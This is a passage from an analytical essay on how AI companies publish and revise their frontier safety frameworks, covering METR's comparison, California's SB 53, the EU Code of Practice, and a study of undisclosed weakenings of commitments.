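METR can compare only what companies publish. If a company doesn't say who could order a pause, nobody can compare its policy with a competitor's on that point. People disagree about how much of a safety policy should be public, and the comparisons provide some evidence on that question.

### Who uses METR's comparison

Researchers have mostly used METR's comparison as background. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cited it within weeks of the first edition as a review of what the existing frameworks had in common. Stelling and colleagues cite it as a descriptive analysis and then add the grades it lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites it twice, for the points that safety frameworks "share many similarities, but differ in key respects" and that developers' approaches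 to technical risk mitigation "vary widely", neither of which depends on METR's counts.

METR put its comparison to a more practical use in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that any developer may copy. The template draws "primarily" on the EU's Code of Practice and "secondarily" on the comparison, and the November 2025 version also draws on California's SB 53. METR says it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. Still, a practice that METR only describes in the comparison could reach a new company's policy through the template.

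There is no documented evidence that METR's comparison influenced California's SB 53 (2025). In the law's opening findings, legislators refer instead to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor had requested. That report discusses the companies' safety frameworks, but none of its 145 references is to METR. SB 53 did influence the comparison, because METR added passages from the law after it passed.

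The comparison may become useful under the law, which requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. It is hard to say what the industry agrees on without a survey of this kind.

### What companies must publish

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, its publication duty covers developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish a framework on their websites and follow it. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within thirty days.

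Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Glassman notes in *California's SB 53* that they must explain the redactions and keep the redacted content for at least five years.

The EU's Code of Practice takes nearly the opposite approach. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full, unredacted framework but have to publish at most a summary, with sensitive material removed. They also send the Office each update within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Kodama and Chen gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

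New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report safety incidents.

Companies often have a better reason to withhold a model's test results than the rules in their safety framework. They can safely state what they do after a model succeeds in helping with a pathogen, but a detailed account of where it succeeded could itself be dangerous. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, and companies may redact this report too. OpenAI's own policy says its disclosures about results and safeguards "may be redacted or summarized where necessary".

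### The case for publishing the full text

Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often favour disclosure to the public over disclosure to regulators alone. Citizens, journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to identify a technology's harms, and governments have limited resources to look for them. Bommasani and colleagues also expect companies to compete on safety once outsiders can see and verify what each one does.

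The best evidence for publishing whole documents comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the twelve companies' frameworks and followed 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven of the companies. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would have learned of it.

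Companies gave some account of what had changed in eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They did not identify 64% of those changes. For about half of the unidentified changes, the company named the general area that had changed but not what had happened to the commitment, and for the rest it gave no indication. Companies failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

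Before its 2025 revision, OpenAI's safety policy said the company would "continue to enable external research and government access". Version 2 has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the difference. Meta went further in March 2025 by changing its framework without changing the version number. The new text no longer covered models that only matched the existing frontier.

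Companies can disclose policy changes more clearly than they sometimes do. When Meta revised its framework in 2026, it stated plainly in the changelog that the response to a "high" risk had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Anthropic now usually publishes a marked-up copy that shows every edit, but it did not do so for version 3.0, the largest revision of its policy. Its announcement of that version did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes.

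Zhu's figures need some caution because Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The coders often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. In an earlier round of coding, 53% of changes had no indication at all, compared with 30% in the final version, although the 64% figure barely changed. Zhu also stresses that a company's silence about a change is not evidence of concealment, since a changelog's writer may think in broad themes.

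Even so, the result counts against the European approach of giving the public a summary. If companies' summaries of their own revisions miss most of the changes, a summary of the whole framework probably won't let outsiders detect a weakened promise. They need the full text and the old versions. Zhu proposes that the law also require companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

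Disclosure alone would not show whether a company keeps its promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the scarcity of outside compliance checks partly to limited public information, but also to the newness of the frameworks and the lack of standardised audits. Bommasani and colleagues also want third-party verification alongside disclosure, and acknowledge the worry that transparency can replace more substantive change.

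### What companies can reasonably withhold

California's legislators and the drafters of the EU's Code accepted that some details should stay private. Bommasani and colleagues agree, and they suggest how to choose which ones. They suggest that general information about risks can usually be public, while the details of a particular vulnerability should go first to the people who can fix it. Publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm, and the company can give commercially sensitive information to the government in confidence. Some people who commented on a draft of their report wanted more of this confidential disclosure.

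METR's comparison can help test a company's claim that a detail is too sensitive to publish. Amazon lists its security methods and xAI does not, and G42 names its governance officials while Google DeepMind no longer names its internal councils. Once one company has published a kind of detail, a general appeal to security is a less convincing reason for another to withhold it. The company withholding it should have a specific reason, and may well have one. For example, Amazon could have misjudged what was safe to reveal, or xAI's defences could work only while attackers don't know about them.

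Disclosing most of METR's nine elements would raise no serious security problem. An attacker could use a description of a company's network layout or of what its misuse monitoring fails to catch. A company also has good reason to keep its test questions private, since a published test soon ends up in the training data of new models. But these concerns apply mainly to the protection of model weights, deployment mitigations and the contents of tests. They do little to explain why a company would not say how often it tests, who can order a pause or how much risk it will accept.

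In the United States, constitutional protection of free speech may also limit what a law can require companies to disclose. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". The date of a test fits that description better than a company's judgement of how much risk is tolerable.

### Undecided, or decided and kept private?

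Readers cannot tell from a published policy why a detail is missing. Google DeepMind may have an internal figure for harm at "severe scale", or it may never have settled on one. METR notes that companies may keep separate compliance documents. An empty cell in its table could mean that a company has no plan, has a private plan, or has put the plan in another document. How worried readers should be depends heavily on which of these is true.

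SB 53's redaction rule helps only a little. If a company redacts a paragraph and explains why, readers at least know the paragraph exists. But a company that leaves the detail out of its framework has nothing to redact or explain. The law makes this easy because it requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and a fairly general statement might satisfy that requirement.

Legislators had considered stricter requirements. An earlier draft required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", and another provision would have made them hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2030, to assess whether they were following their own protocols, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators removed both, and a California State Assembly committee analysis lists "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the amendments.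 Another Assembly analysis lists the advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors of the bill, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, as opponents of an earlier draft.

Some people can find out whether a gap in a company's published framework means that the company has no policy or that it hasn't published one. The EU's AI Office can ask about a gap in a framework that it has received in full. Employees know what their company has decided, and SB 53 protects those in California who report a breach of the published framework to the authorities. But none of this tells the public much or helps METR fill in its table.

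A company could clear up most of the ambiguity without revealing anything sensitive by saying, for each topic, whether it has made a decision and, if it is withholding that decision, why. For example, it could write "We have set a limit and shared it with the AI Office," which would let an assessor know that the limit exists without giving an attacker anything useful.

### Voluntary policies and compliance documents

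Anthropic and OpenAI have made the problem harder by splitting their commitments between a voluntary policy and a separate legal compliance document. Anthropic first issued its compliance document on 19 December 2025, and OpenAI followed in May 2026.

A company may reasonably use a separate document for ambitions that it would not want a court to enforce, and regulators may want a document organised around the law's own headings. But a company can now remove a commitment from its main policy while keeping it in another document. In its old policy, Anthropic said it expected independent validation of its security risk assessments, an audit of a sample of its controls, and periodic testing by well-known outside experts. It dropped this passage in version 3.0. Zhu traced the passage to the compliance framework, where Anthropic says that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently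 reviewed". Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 does not connect the dropped passage to the framework.

Anthropic kept a less specific version of the audits, but someone who read only the main policy and not the other document would think it had abandoned them. METR's comparison predates the split at both companies, so this problem does not yet affect its table.

The compliance document is also harder to follow over time. Anthropic has published every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but Zhu found that it had withdrawn the first three of the four versions of its compliance framework from the portal that hosts the framework. Anthropic lists the changes between versions, but outsiders cannot check that list against the withdrawn texts.

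The division also matters for enforcement, because California's fines are for violating the "frontier AI framework". If that is the compliance document, a company may not be fined for breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy. The company might still violate SB 53 if the promise amounted to a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which the law also prohibits.

xAI's latest revision raises a question about the publication duty itself. Zhu counted 44 material changes between the versions of December 2025 and June 2026, and found no changelog, announcement or other explanation. If xAI's revenue makes it a large developer, and if these changes add up to a "material modification", SB 53 required it to publish a justification within thirty days. The law does not define that term. Zhu does not accuse xAI of a breach, and failing to find a justification is weaker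 than showing that none exists. The revision does show that a dispute over compliance could turn on the text of a framework even when nobody alleges that a model was unsafe.

### Does legal force make policies vaguer?

Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. A company that commits to testing every three months breaks the law if it takes four, but it probably wouldn't if it had only committed to testing "regularly". On this argument, the law leads companies to publish more documents but put less in them.

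Some of the 2026 revisions seem to bring company policies more in line with the EU's Code. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how its framework might need to improve. It now promises one at least every twelve months, the minimum in the Code, and its changelog describes the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". In June 2026, xAI removed its limit on how often a model may lie in the MASK test, one of the few exact numbers in METR's comparison. It replaced the limit with a description of acceptance criteria for each "systemic risk", which is the Code's term. Anthropic's language on security audits seems to have changed in the same direction.

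The timing gives the argument less support, because companies were already weakening their commitments before California could fine them. In revisions completed before 2026, Zhu classified 78% of the material changes to existing commitments as weakenings, compared with 72% in revisions completed since. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments and strengthened slightly more of the existing ones than it weakened.

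This test is imperfect. Zhu measured whether commitments became weaker, which is not quite the same as becoming vaguer, and a dozen revisions are too few to isolate the effect of a law. Companies also knew the rules were coming, so some may have adjusted their wording early.

The small fines are another reason for doubt. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Repeated violations would cost more, and a finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would embarrass it, but the fine for a single missed deadline gives it little reason to rewrite a policy.

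There is better support for the narrower claim that a company may lower its own commitment to match a legal minimum. Microsoft comes close to saying that it did this. In that case, the law's binding force is less of a problem than how much the law requires, and SB 53 requires little detail. New York's law will provide a better test from January 2027, because companies that must publish more detailed frameworks there can no longer say that the law requires only a general description.
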